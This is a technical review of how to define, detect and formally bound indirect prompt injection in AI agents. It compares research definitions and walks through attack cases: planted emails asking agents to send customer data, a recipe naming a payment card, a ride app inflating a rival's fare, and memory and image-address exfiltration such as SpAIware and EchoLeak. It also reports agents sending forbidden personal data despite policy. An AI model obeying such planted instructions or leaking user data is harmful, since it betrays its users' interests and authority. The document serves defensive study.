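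Suppose an agent is summarising customer emails, and one contains an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address. If the agent does so, $I$ returns the email and $L$ returns its unauthenticated sender. Sending the data does not help summarise the emails, so $H_a = 0$ and both conditions hold.

The payment card case is harder to decide. The user has told the assistant to order ingredients for tonight's dinner. The recipe page contains a line telling it to pay with a particular card, identified by its last four digits, and the assistant does so. Siu and colleagues write that this violates security because only the user should choose the card, even though the trajectory and the purchase both serve the user's objective. They use the case to show why source authorisation is needed in addition to task and action alignment.

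Their combined definition of a secure action gives a different answer. Write $T$ for task alignment, $A$ for action alignment, $D$ for data isolation, and $S$ for the statement that every source behind the action is authenticated. The definition is then

$\text{secure} \iff T \land A \land (S \lor A) \land D$

Siu and colleagues put "or $A$" in the bracket to allow for recipes, since an unauthenticated source may direct an action that serves the task. However, the definition already requires $A$ on its own. Whenever $A$ is true the bracket is true, and whenever $A$ is false the action has already failed. The definition therefore simplifies to

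$\text{secure} \iff T \land A \land D$

and source authorisation never affects the result, although the paper describes all four properties as individually necessary. In the card case, the paper stipulates that $T$ and $A$ hold. The purchase is therefore secure unless it violates data isolation, and it isn't an injection under the injection formula either, because $H_a = 1$.

Data isolation could catch it only if the graph stops the recipe site from influencing the payment. If the card details go to the shop in the same order as the ingredients, a rule against that flow would also stop the assistant from ordering the tofu that the recipe calls for. The graph would have to represent the payment as a separate destination, and the paper doesn't say whether it does.

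A reviewer who applies the formula as written will clear any session in which the agent achieved what the user wanted but an outsider dictated one of the terms. *Task Shield*, an earlier approach, has a similar limitation. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes it as assessing whether instructions and actions contribute to the user's objective, and buying the right ingredients does contribute, even when an outsider has dictated a term of the purchase.

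The same gap appears on a larger scale in product recommendations. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies sellers who add instructions to their own product information so that a personal assistant will promote the product. The resulting recommendation can be relevant, factually accurate and within the assistant's normal permissions. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the instructions raised simulated users' acceptance rate for the seller's product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. Real users may be harder to persuade. Each product met the user's core requirements, so a reviewer who checks only whether the recommendation served the task may well find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that the seller exceeds its authority, since permission to publish product information doesn't include permission to direct the customer's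 assistant.

### Authority over a particular decision

One possible repair is to drop the condition about the task. The July paper by Siu and colleagues does this by defining indirect injection solely as a violation of source authorisation, in which external content contains instructions and the agent acts on them as if they were authoritative. The choice of card now counts as injection. Read literally, the definition also covers the oven temperature, because the temperature comes from the same unauthenticated page. A list of approved sources can't separate the two cases, because approving the page would allow both and excluding it would forbid both.

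To separate injections from legitimate instructions, a definition has to specify which decisions a source may make. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) proposes that external content is an injection when it attempts to influence a decision that its source is not authorised to determine. For example, a recipe may determine the cooking temperature because the user asked the assistant to follow it, but it has no authority over a payment, even if the purchase would help with dinner.

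Zhang and colleagues, who work at Amazon, turned this into three conditions for their benchmark:

1. The attacker controls content that the agent encounters while doing the user's task, and writes it using only what someone in that role would know, or makes things up.
2. The user's request settles the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different outcome.
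3. Accepting the content would produce a harmful outcome specified in advance.

The definition doesn't require an instruction, so it also covers some false data. In one case, a user asks the agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and says that the refund should follow the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. This claim is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that information.

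Users can also give an outside source complete authority over an action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker can add an item without any special wording. The paper excludes such cases from what its defence is meant to stop, but includes partial delegation, as when a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language may determine which of the two the agent emails, but the page has no authority to add Carol as a recipient.

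It is less clear that the to-do list involves no manipulation. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the user who pointed the assistant to a tampered wiki page had not delegated authority to the line someone else added. A reviewer who follows that reasoning would ask what the user expected to find on the list. An extra errand might fall within the delegation, but a transfer of the user's savings would not.

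The table compares the main definitions by the six conditions. In Damianakis and Psounis's definition, the attacker embeds text designed to make the model treat it as a high-authority instruction and depart from the intent of the system prompt or the user. Under this definition, the attacker must aim at that effect but need not achieve it.

| Definition | External content read | Contains an instruction | Author lacks authority | Internal resources in reach | Behaviour changes | Change does not serve the task |
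|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any data input | Yes | Not stated | Not required | Yes | Yes, another task replaces it |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Yes | Yes, or text built to pass as one | Implied | Not required | Intended | Intended |
| Siu and colleagues, March | Yes | Yes, judged by its effect | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes |
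| Siu and colleagues, July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Not required | Yes, over the decision | Not required | Intended | Intended |

None of them requires the agent to have access to internal resources. An agent with no access to private data can still give its user a summary that a stranger has altered. Access affects how much damage an attempt could do, and a reviewer needs to establish it before considering a leak. But a lack of access is no reason to dismiss an attempt.

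### When the agent ignores the instruction

Suppose the agent reads the email asking for customer data, summarises it with the others and sends nothing. Liu and colleagues would not count this as an injection, because the application did not accomplish the injected task. Both papers by Siu and colleagues also require the agent to have acted on the instruction. The March version counts an input as an instruction only if it caused an action, so under that definition the ignored request was not an instruction.

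Zhang and colleagues would count the email because their definition covers what the content attempts. Damianakis and Psounis would also count it. They assess success separately with a judge, $\text{JUDGE}(R, O)$, which decides whether the response $R$ achieves the attacker's objective $O$ in violation of the rules the application runs under.

How the four sessions below are classified depends on the definition. The table's entries for Wen and colleagues compare only actions, count any outside instruction as injected, and rely on the assumption that the assistant would otherwise have chosen a different temperature or card.

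| Session | Instruction in the data | Wen and colleagues | Siu and colleagues, March formula | Siu and colleagues, July, read literally | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses the recipe's oven temperature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The agent sends the customer data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent ignores the request for customer data | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
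| The assistant pays with the card the page named | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Recording attempts and successes separately is more useful than choosing a definition that covers only one of them. A company that logs only successes can't tell whether its agent resisted a hundred attacks or encountered none. If it logs every attempt as an incident, a model that reliably ignores planted text will look as bad as one that follows it.

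The user's own task also needs a separate entry. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) scores the two results as $\Phi_{adv}(\tau) = 1$ if the attacker's task succeeds in trace $\tau$, and $\Phi_u(\tau) = 1$ if the user's does. The assistant that forwards the contact list and also delivers a good summary scores 1 on both, so a satisfied user is not evidence that the attack failed. An agent that refuses to continue after seeing the planted text scores 0 on both, because the attack fails but the user gets no summary.

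Manipulation attempts are easy to miss in a log of an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues had a model read the traces of two agents, based on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and label how each had responded to planted content. With no defence in place, the GLM-5 agent followed the content in 12.9 percent of runs and the Sonnet 4.5 agent in 12.0 percent. The GLM-5 agent explicitly resisted in 25.1 percent of runs, compared with 44.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. In most of the remaining runs, including 61.5 percent of all GLM-5 runs, the agent showed no observable response. A reviewer would have to read the tool results to find the attempts in those runs.

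Planted content counts as a manipulation attempt only if the agent has read it. Zhang and colleagues use a separate label, "absent", for planted material that never appears in the trace. If a mailbox search does not return a hostile email, the current session contains no attempt, although the email is still a threat to later sessions.

### Steering that nobody intended

Definitions based on effects also cover messages from people who meant no harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed authority that the user had not given, for instance that company policy had already authorised the user's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The other was neutral, saying for instance only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only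 for a summary, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 percent of the neutral ones.

The rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the neutral emails are a useful test of the definitions. The sender is unauthenticated, the email prompted the reply, and replying does not serve a request for a summary. Under the March formula, every such reply is therefore an injection, even though the sender was only being polite. A better description is that the agent exceeded its instructions.

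Something similar happens with Siu and colleagues' example of task drift, in which the cooking assistant adds a new frying pan to the order because the recipe recommends a particular brand. They call this task drift rather than injection because no external source commanded the purchase. But they also define an instruction as any input that caused an action, and the recommendation caused the purchase. If buying the pan does not serve the request for ingredients, the formula classifies the purchase as an injection.

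Both cases suggest that the definition of a manipulation attempt should require some purpose on the author's part, as Damianakis and Psounis's does. A reviewer usually has to infer that purpose from the text. A recipe that recommends a pan to its readers is ordinary advertising. If the page tells AI assistants to put the pan in the basket without mentioning it, the author was plainly writing for the agent. Some text will fall between these, and when nobody can establish its purpose, it is better to log the agent's mistake than to accuse the sender.

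Software that reads only the email is little help here. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, on their pairs of emails. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen email with a false claim of authority above a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59.

### Why attribution is only approximate

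The contextual definition depends on $I$ and $L$, which nobody can compute exactly. Siu and colleagues compare these functions to the ideal functionalities of cryptography, which specify what a perfect system would do without implying that anyone can build it.

For $L$, the difficulty is tracking where text came from after the agent has processed it, for example through the mid-session summaries that Fei and colleagues studied.

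$I$ is harder still, because every part of the context can affect what the model does next. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that influence is a matter of degree, but their function either returns an input or doesn't. They call instruction attribution an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Asking the agent why it acted is unreliable because, according to He and colleagues, a compromised model can invent a justification for whatever the attacker wanted.

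One workable substitute is leave-one-out attribution. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this method to delete one passage of the context at a time and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. A proposed action that depends more on an outside passage than on the user's request is a sign of injection.

AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, reruns the agent to test whether outside content caused a tool call. Before each call, it gives the model a version of the outside content that keeps the information but weakens anything that works as a command. If the model no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard treats the outside content as the likely cause. The rerun uses the original history up to that step, because otherwise small differences in planning would accumulate and make the two runs diverge for unrelated reasons. AttriGuard also compares the calls by meaning, since a model may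 phrase the same call differently each time. The method applies only to tool calls, so it can't be used to explain why a summary is slanted.

Even a perfect measurement of influence would not settle who had authority over an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the user doesn't give Alice's account number, the agent has to look it up with a banking tool, and the transfer then depends on what the tool returns. The tool supplied the account number, but the user still chose the recipient.

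They built 24 sets of matched cases around this distinction. In one comparison, the action stayed the same and only the source of one required value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. In the other, the action itself became unauthorised, for example by sending the money to someone else. They scored both with a signal reconstructed from CausalArmor's published description. With both scoring models, the harmless change made the action look more like an attack in all 24 sets. On average, it also moved the score further than the change that made the action unauthorised.

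The unauthorised actions still scored worse overall, so the score carries some information. But a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any legitimate action missed most of the unauthorised ones. The cases were constructed, and Ahad and colleagues supplied the actions rather than letting an agent choose them, so the result doesn't give an error rate for real use. Still, a reviewer should use such a score only as evidence of what influenced an action, and check the user's request to find out whether the action was authorised.

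### When authority is unclear

Sometimes the request alone doesn't show whether a message is a manipulation attempt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The answer depends on whether the approval is real, since a legitimate request would contain the same instruction.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases through contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be passed on. They extend the theory from information to actions and argue that an injection typically misrepresents one of these five factors, for example by forging a sender or inventing an approval, so that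 the action would be appropriate if the claim were true. They conclude, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some honest requests, because the agent may be unable to check the claim when it has to act.

A reviewer can usually judge the email better than the agent could, because the session is over and the reviewer can ask the head of department about the approval. The reviewer should still judge whether the email was a manipulation attempt separately from whether the agent had good reason to believe it. If the approval was false, the email was a manipulation attempt, even if the agent had every reason to believe it.

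Careful people also disagree about authority. When Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark, two annotators independently checked 111 draft cases against the three conditions. They agreed on 92.8 percent of cases about the attacker's control of the content and on 98.2 percent about the harmful outcome. They agreed on only 84.7 percent about whether the request settled the decision and the attacker wanted something else, even though the cases were written to make the source of authority explicit. Real requests are vaguer. If neither the user's words nor the organisation's records establish who could make a decision, the reviewer should record the question of authority as unresolved.

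## Deciding whether internal data leaked because of it

Agents often send private data to outsiders because their users want them to. An assistant that arranges meetings has to tell people when its user is free, and one that orders dinner has to give the shop an address. If private data left the agent in a session that also contains a manipulation attempt, the reviewer has to work out whether the attempt was the cause. The task may have called for the data, or the agent may have shared too much on its own. To judge this, the reviewer can compare what the agent sent with what it would have sent had it ignored the outsider's instructions.

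### Noninterference

The strictest definition of a leak comes from the theory of noninterference, which computer scientists developed at the research institute SRI long before AI agents existed. As SRI describes it, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. By this definition, private data leaks if anything an outsider sees depends on it.

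Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, applies this to agents. For a run $\tau$, let $\mathrm{Act}(\tau)$ be the content the attacker supplied and $\mathrm{Obs}(\tau)$ the tool calls the attacker can see, such as messages sent to the attacker's address. Noninterference requires that

$\mathrm{Act}(\tau_1) = \mathrm{Act}(\tau_2) \implies \mathrm{Obs}(\tau_1) = \mathrm{Obs}(\tau_2)$

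for any two runs, whatever the user's private data is in each. The definition compares two runs, so one log is not enough to apply it. A message that offers a meeting on Tuesday at three may depend on the user's calendar, or the assistant may offer that time to everyone. Running the assistant again with a different calendar would help to show which.

An assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's availability would fail this test even if nobody attacked it. If the user is free on Tuesday in one run and busy in the other, the same request gets two different replies. To pass, the assistant would have to send the same reply whatever the calendar contained, which would make it useless for arranging meetings.

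### Declassification

The usual remedy is to let a system release some secrets on purpose, which computer scientists call declassification. Many systems could not work without it. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a password check, where even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong.

Declassification needs a release policy. Sabelfeld and Sands classify these policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Omitting one of these can make a policy unsafe. They describe a policy that lets a shop's records reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number.

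A release policy can be written as a function $\delta$ that keeps the permitted part of the private data and drops the rest. If two sets of private data $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ have $\delta(\sigma_1) = \delta(\sigma_2)$, an outsider who supplies the same content in both cases must see the same thing. For the calendar assistant, $\delta$ could keep the hours when the user is free and drop the names of the appointments. The assistant may then offer Tuesday at three, but it violates the policy if its reply reveals that the user is at the dentist at two.

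This works, but somebody has to write $\delta$ for every task, and a general assistant may answer a meeting request, file an expense claim and book a flight in one morning. The data isolation property of Siu and colleagues similarly needs someone to supply its graph of permitted flows. Dongol also objects that a release policy describes what the agent may release, not what an injection adds. An agent can break the policy without an outsider's help, so the reviewer can't tell from a violation what caused it.

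### A reference agent that never obeys

Relative security, an alternative that Dongol and three colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the policy from the task itself. They introduced it for processors that save time by guessing what a program will do next and running ahead. A program is relatively secure if running ahead leaks nothing that running the program in order wouldn't leak.

An agent is compared with a reference agent. Both follow a plan that a trusted planner fixes from the user's request before the agent reads any external content. Both run under the same runtime monitor, a trusted program that allows or denies each tool call and each read of external content. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in external content. It still reads that content as data, so it can summarise an email or decide whether the email is a meeting request.

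An agent leaks the pair $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ if some content from the attacker makes it behave in visibly different ways for these two values of the private data. It is relatively secure if, for every pair,

$\mathrm{leak}_{\text{agent}}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \implies \mathrm{leak}_{\text{reference}}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$

where both agents start from the same stored memory. The attacker's content may differ between the two sides of the implication. In effect, the test is whether the attacker could have learned as much by sending something that the task handles in the normal way.

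Three of Dongol's examples show how this works. In the first, a user asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up the user's private account number, reads the email and shows the summary. None of these planned steps sends data to anyone, but the agent can fetch web pages, and the attacker's email leads the model to request a web address that contains the account number. The reference agent would have sent nothing, whatever the email contained.

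In the second example, the user has authorised the agent to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email tells the agent to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the agent sends it anyway. In the third, the agent also has a private reset code from another task, and an email gets it to send the code as well.

| Example | What the plan sends to outsiders | What the attacker obtains | Could any email obtain it from the reference agent? | Does the injection add a leak? |
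|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Nothing | The account number | No | Yes |
| Meeting reply | The calendar, on request | The calendar | Yes, a meeting request | No |
| Reset code | The calendar, on request | The reset code | No | Yes |

The agent obeys the attacker in all three cases, but in the meeting reply the attacker learns only what an ordinary request would have revealed. As Dongol points out, the agent still did something the user hadn't authorised, so a reviewer should record that the manipulation succeeded but caused no additional leak. The result also depends on the plan. If the user had limited replies to colleagues and the attacker could not pose as one, the reference agent would not have revealed the calendar in response to any email from the attacker, so obeying the same instruction would have caused a leak.

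This approach only requires determining whether the reference agent could have revealed the same information as the message. It avoids a difficulty with definitions of injection that depend on attribution, which require establishing which passage in the context caused the message.

Relative security can be too lenient, however. Suppose the task lets an outsider guess a four-digit code and tells them whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the code itself. For any two codes, the reference agent also gives different answers if the outsider happens to guess one of them. The injected agent therefore passes, even though it reveals the whole code while the reference agent reveals only whether one guess is right. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, fixes the attacker's content in the reference runs without regard to the secret, so the agent can no longer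 pass because of a lucky guess.

### Testing for a leak

Searching outgoing messages for private data will miss some leaks. In one of Dongol's examples, the software labels private values and blocks any message that contains one. A plan has a separate model answer a question about the user's notes and an email, then sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither digit is private, so both pass the check. But if the email makes the answer depend on the notes, the digit reveals something about them. *The LLMbda Calculus* makes a similar criticism of security guarantees that are based on tracking data but ignore how the data affects which branch a program takes.

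When Dongol proves that an agent leaks, the proof also provides a test, which consists of two values of the private data, one piece of attacker content, and the visible difference between the two runs. A tester can run the same test on a copy of a real agent with invented data. But a real model's output varies between runs, so the tester also needs repeated runs in which the private data stays the same.

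*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the test can be without those repeats. The researchers gave two DeepSeek models invented customer profiles that differed only in income, and told them not to use the income when preparing a product offer. The outputs differed in 58 of 60 pairs with different incomes, but they also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording and in the review status field. The product tier, where an effect of income would have mattered, was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the models were allowed to choose the tier by income, they did so in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect on that field.

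### Withdrawing tools before the agent reads

Dongol uses the term "fence" for when the monitor withdraws tools because external content is about to enter the agent's context. According to the fence theorem, injections add no leak if, at the first read of external content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds for every plan and for any choice of which content the model treats as instructions.

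An injected call is denied, and the attacker can't see the denial. The reference agent waits while this happens. Both agents otherwise take the same steps, so the attacker sees the same messages in the same order from each.

The theorem assumes that each obeyed instruction produces a single tool call. It also assumes that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the monitor's responses. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must also not go on obeying injections for ever. Dongol lists seven further conditions that the surrounding software has to meet:

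- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every tool call and every read of external content goes through the monitor.
- External content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A denied call has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user an answer must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
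- A new session clears everything the model retained from external content.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

When the monitor withdraws the agent's sending tool matters because a model can obey an instruction at any point after reading it. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret can still allow a leak, because the agent's memory may already hold private data from an earlier session. The monitor therefore has to withdraw the tool no later than the first read of external content.

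A fence doesn't hinder the summariser, since summarising an email never required fetching a web page, but it can interfere with other tasks. Dongol models a reported attack through the GitHub connector, described by Willison, in which the agent published private data in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Withdrawing the tool that creates pull requests stops the attack, but if the user wanted the agent to fix the issue, the fix may also need a pull request, which the fence would block.

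Relative security doesn't detect this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tool. Even a monitor that denies every call meets the criterion. Anyone who relies on it has to check separately that the agent can still do its work.

The monitor can safely return the tools only after a new session has cleared the external content, and stored memory can make even this unsafe. SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that a security researcher reported in 2024, used a web page or document to plant an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses carried the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model of the attack, the monitor restores image loading at each new session and doesn't count the saved memory as external content. If the monitor does count the memory, it withdraws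 the image tool when the memory loads, and the fence theorem applies again.

### Approving a tool and approving a message

With user approval, an agent can send something after it has read external content, whereas a fence on the sending tool would block it. How much protection user approval gives depends on what the user approves.

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent repeatedly reads an email, takes a reply that the user has approved, and sends it. The approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message. If the model follows an injected instruction after the approval but before the agent sends the reply, the agent can send private data to the attacker instead. The injected call uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply that the user wanted.

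In a second version, the user approves the exact message. The monitor allows an injected call only if it would send that same message, so the attacker receives only the approved replies. Dongol proves this for every injection that uses the sending tool, again provided that the model eventually stops following the injected instructions. A small exception arises when the private data is identical to the approved reply. An injected call can then send the reply one step early, and an attacker who can time the agent's steps learns that the two match.

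A dialogue that asks only whether the assistant may send an email gives much weaker protection than one that shows the message and permits only that message. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, similarly binds each release to one exact payload and recipient, though it doesn't establish noninterference.

### What the proofs cover

Of 25 small example agents, Dongol judges ten secure and nine leaky. The verdict on the other six depends on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example. One agent, for instance, may fetch only a single approved web address, which stops an email from making it send a secret to another address. But if the injected instruction tells the agent to fetch the approved page only when the secret has a certain value, an attacker who can see whether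 the request went out learns something about the secret.

The definitions, theorems and examples take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Claude Code helped to write them, and Isabelle checked every proof, so the theorems follow from the definitions. The proofs don't show whether a particular product satisfies the assumptions.

The largest gap concerns agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes. They have no plan fixed before the first external read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The email assistant described earlier is such an agent, because its model decides what to do next after reading the twelve emails. A reviewer can still ask what the assistant would have sent in response to the user's request if it had ignored the stranger's instructions, but the answer is a judgement about the request and no theorem supports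 it.

The theory also leaves out side channels (indirect signals such as patterns in network traffic) and tools whose reply depends on the call. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine that the agent uses sees the query before choosing the answer. The attacker model behind the fence theorem compares only runs that send the attacker the same number of messages, so it can miss information leaked through the number of messages.

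Harm without a leak is outside the scope of this first paper too. A follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), adds a test called relative integrity, which an agent's actions pass if the reference agent could have taken them given the same trusted inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. An injected second payment fails the test because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. An injected change of payee passes because an invoice that named the attacker as payee would have had the same effect.

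An agent can pass the test for relative integrity and fail the one for relative security. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data in the address of an image in its answer. Copilot places such images in its answers anyway, so it passes relative integrity in Dongol's model. It fails relative security because the address carried private data. An agent can also pass both tests when one run of the reference agent reveals the data and another takes the actions, even if no single run does both. Dongol therefore adds a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both. The fence theorem extends to both new properties.

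### Private data in ordinary tool calls

Relative security counts as a leak only what an injection adds. If the plan itself sends too much, the reference agent also sends too much, so the excess doesn't count. Dongol proves that if the reference agent reveals no more than a policy $\delta$ allows, neither does a relatively secure agent. Someone still has to check that the reference agent stays within $\delta$, and experiments in 2026 suggest that agents often share too much even when nobody is attacking them.

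*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. With an ordinary system prompt, 81 to 88 percent of the tool calls included private data that the tool didn't need. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital when the city would have been enough. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the rate to between 36 and 76 percent, depending on the model. The sample is small and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

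*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on 389 tasks, using working email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. The agent's final action disclosed protected information in 33.4 percent of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 58.8 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A general instruction to respect privacy lowered the average across five models only from 46.8 to 43.0 percent. These figures don't show how often agents leak in normal use, because the tasks came from scenarios written to test privacy. Three language models judged the results by majority vote, and no human had checked their verdicts. Even so, the rates are high enough that a reviewer who finds private data in a tool call can't assume an attacker was responsible.

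Dong and colleagues studied a case between ordinary oversharing and an obvious injection. An agent preparing a product offer is allowed to see a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but a policy forbids sending them. In most sessions, a memo from an outsider presents these details as necessary, for example for compliance. The agent can break the policy just by filling in a few extra fields, without using an unusual tool or abandoning its task.

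They define a violation by the data item $d$, its source $s$, the purpose $p$, the destination $r$ and the field $f$ that the agent fills in:

$\text{violation} \iff \text{present}(d) \land \text{generated}(d, f) \land \neg\,\text{allow}(s, d, p, r, f)$

The first condition means that the agent had the item in its context, and the second means that the item appeared in the tool call. The third separates access to the item from permission to send it, and that permission depends on all five details. For example, the agent may know the customer's occupation in order to direct a support request but not be allowed to send it to a marketing service.

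Across five models, 60 of 120 sessions produced a tool call containing at least one of four forbidden details, and these calls contained 3.25 of them on average. The prompt included the restriction in 90 sessions, 40 of which still produced a violation. With the strictest policy wording, the two DeepSeek models produced no violations in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models produced eight in 18.

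The researchers captured these proposed calls on the test machine and sent nothing to an outside service. In a real case, a reviewer should check whether the application ran the call, because a monitor may have blocked it or removed the forbidden fields. The model's written response does not reliably show what the call contained. The DeepSeek models committed 26 of the 60 violations, but their responses never contained the wording the researchers used as a sign that a model was knowingly making an exception to the policy.

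The total also doesn't show how many violations the memo caused. One session in six had no memo, only empty fields for the customer's details, and Dong and colleagues don't report those sessions separately. Some models may have filled in the fields because they were there. To attribute a violation to the memo, a reviewer would have to run the same task several times with and without the memo and compare how often the forbidden details appear.

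## Deciding whether an output was distorted when nothing leaked

An agent can keep all its user's data private and still give the user a worse result because of something an outsider wrote. A summary may leave out a customer's complaint, or an assistant may book the more expensive of two rides. An output is distorted if the answer or action no longer serves the user as the task required. The term describes only the result. An agent can also produce a false summary by mistake, so the reviewer still has to find the cause.

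Distortion takes three main forms, and the reviewer checks each against something different:

| Form | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| False or slanted answer | A summary omits a complaint because another email told AI assistants to leave it out | The material the agent read |
| Altered action within the task | The agent pays the refund the user asked for, but in the amount the buyer claimed | The terms the user set, or the record the user named |
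| Choice tilted toward a supplier | The agent recommends a product because the seller's page told it to | The alternatives, on the facts the agent had |

An altered action is harder to notice than a message to an unknown address, because the agent uses the tool the task calls for and only an amount, a date or a name is wrong.

### The overstated fare

One published case combines an altered action with a choice tilted toward a supplier. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, gave an assistant two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and asked it to book whichever was cheaper. They had written both apps themselves and made Quick Ride the hostile one. Each app comes with a description that tells the model how to use it, and Quick Ride's description also told the model to add $10 to Metro Hail's fares. A poster on the same system, *SECGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024),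 gives the figures:

| | Metro Hail | Quick Ride | Cheaper ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fares | $51.80 | $57.00 | Metro Hail |
| Fares the agent compared | $61.80 | $57.00 | Quick Ride |

The agent booked Quick Ride, so the user paid $5.20 more than necessary, or about 10 percent. The loss is smaller than the $10 overstatement, and it depends on how close the fares were. Let $m$ be Metro Hail's true fare, $q$ Quick Ride's fare and $d$ the amount added. The choice changes only if

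$m < q < m + d$

and the user then loses $q - m$. If Quick Ride had charged $50, the agent would have booked it anyway, and at $65 it would still have booked Metro Hail. The agent would have used a false fare in both cases, but a reviewer who looked only at the booking would have found nothing wrong.

The agent correctly reported in its final message that it had booked Quick Ride for $57, but the user could not tell from this that it had altered the other fare. The evidence was in the agent's plan, which included a step that added $10 to Metro Hail's fare. Wu and colleagues also ran the request on a version of the assistant that handles each app with a separate model, so that one app's description can't affect how the assistant treats another. That version booked Metro Hail at $51.80. This is a single demonstration with GPT-4, now an old model, so it shows that the outcome is possible but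 not how common it is.

A test for leaks finds nothing here, because both apps receive the pick-up point and destination whichever one gets the booking. Dongol's test of relative integrity would probably not flag the booking either, because Quick Ride could have won it by quoting a false low fare, even with an agent that ignores outside instructions. The case is a manipulation because Quick Ride's developer may set Quick Ride's fares but has no authority over Metro Hail's.

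### Testing whether each step serves the user

In December 2024, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed checking whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goals, instead of whether it looks harmful. A language model does the checking in three steps:

1. It extracts every instruction from each new message, including implied ones. Those from the user form a list of user tasks, $T_u$.
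2. It gives each instruction from another source, and each tool call the agent proposes, a score $c(e, t)$ from 0 to 1 for how much the item $e$ helps with the user task $t$.
3. It adds up the scores and flags the item as misaligned if

$\sum_{t \in T_u} c(e, t) = 0$

Task Shield then blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent what the user asked for. If the misaligned instruction came from a tool result, the agent receives the result with a warning attached.

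Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The most effective of three kinds of attack succeeded in 47.69 percent of cases without Task Shield and 2.07 percent with it. While under attack, the agent completed 50.08 percent of its users' tasks without Task Shield and 69.79 percent with it. These are good results against instructions unrelated to the user's request, such as a command to send a stranger money while the agent is booking travel.

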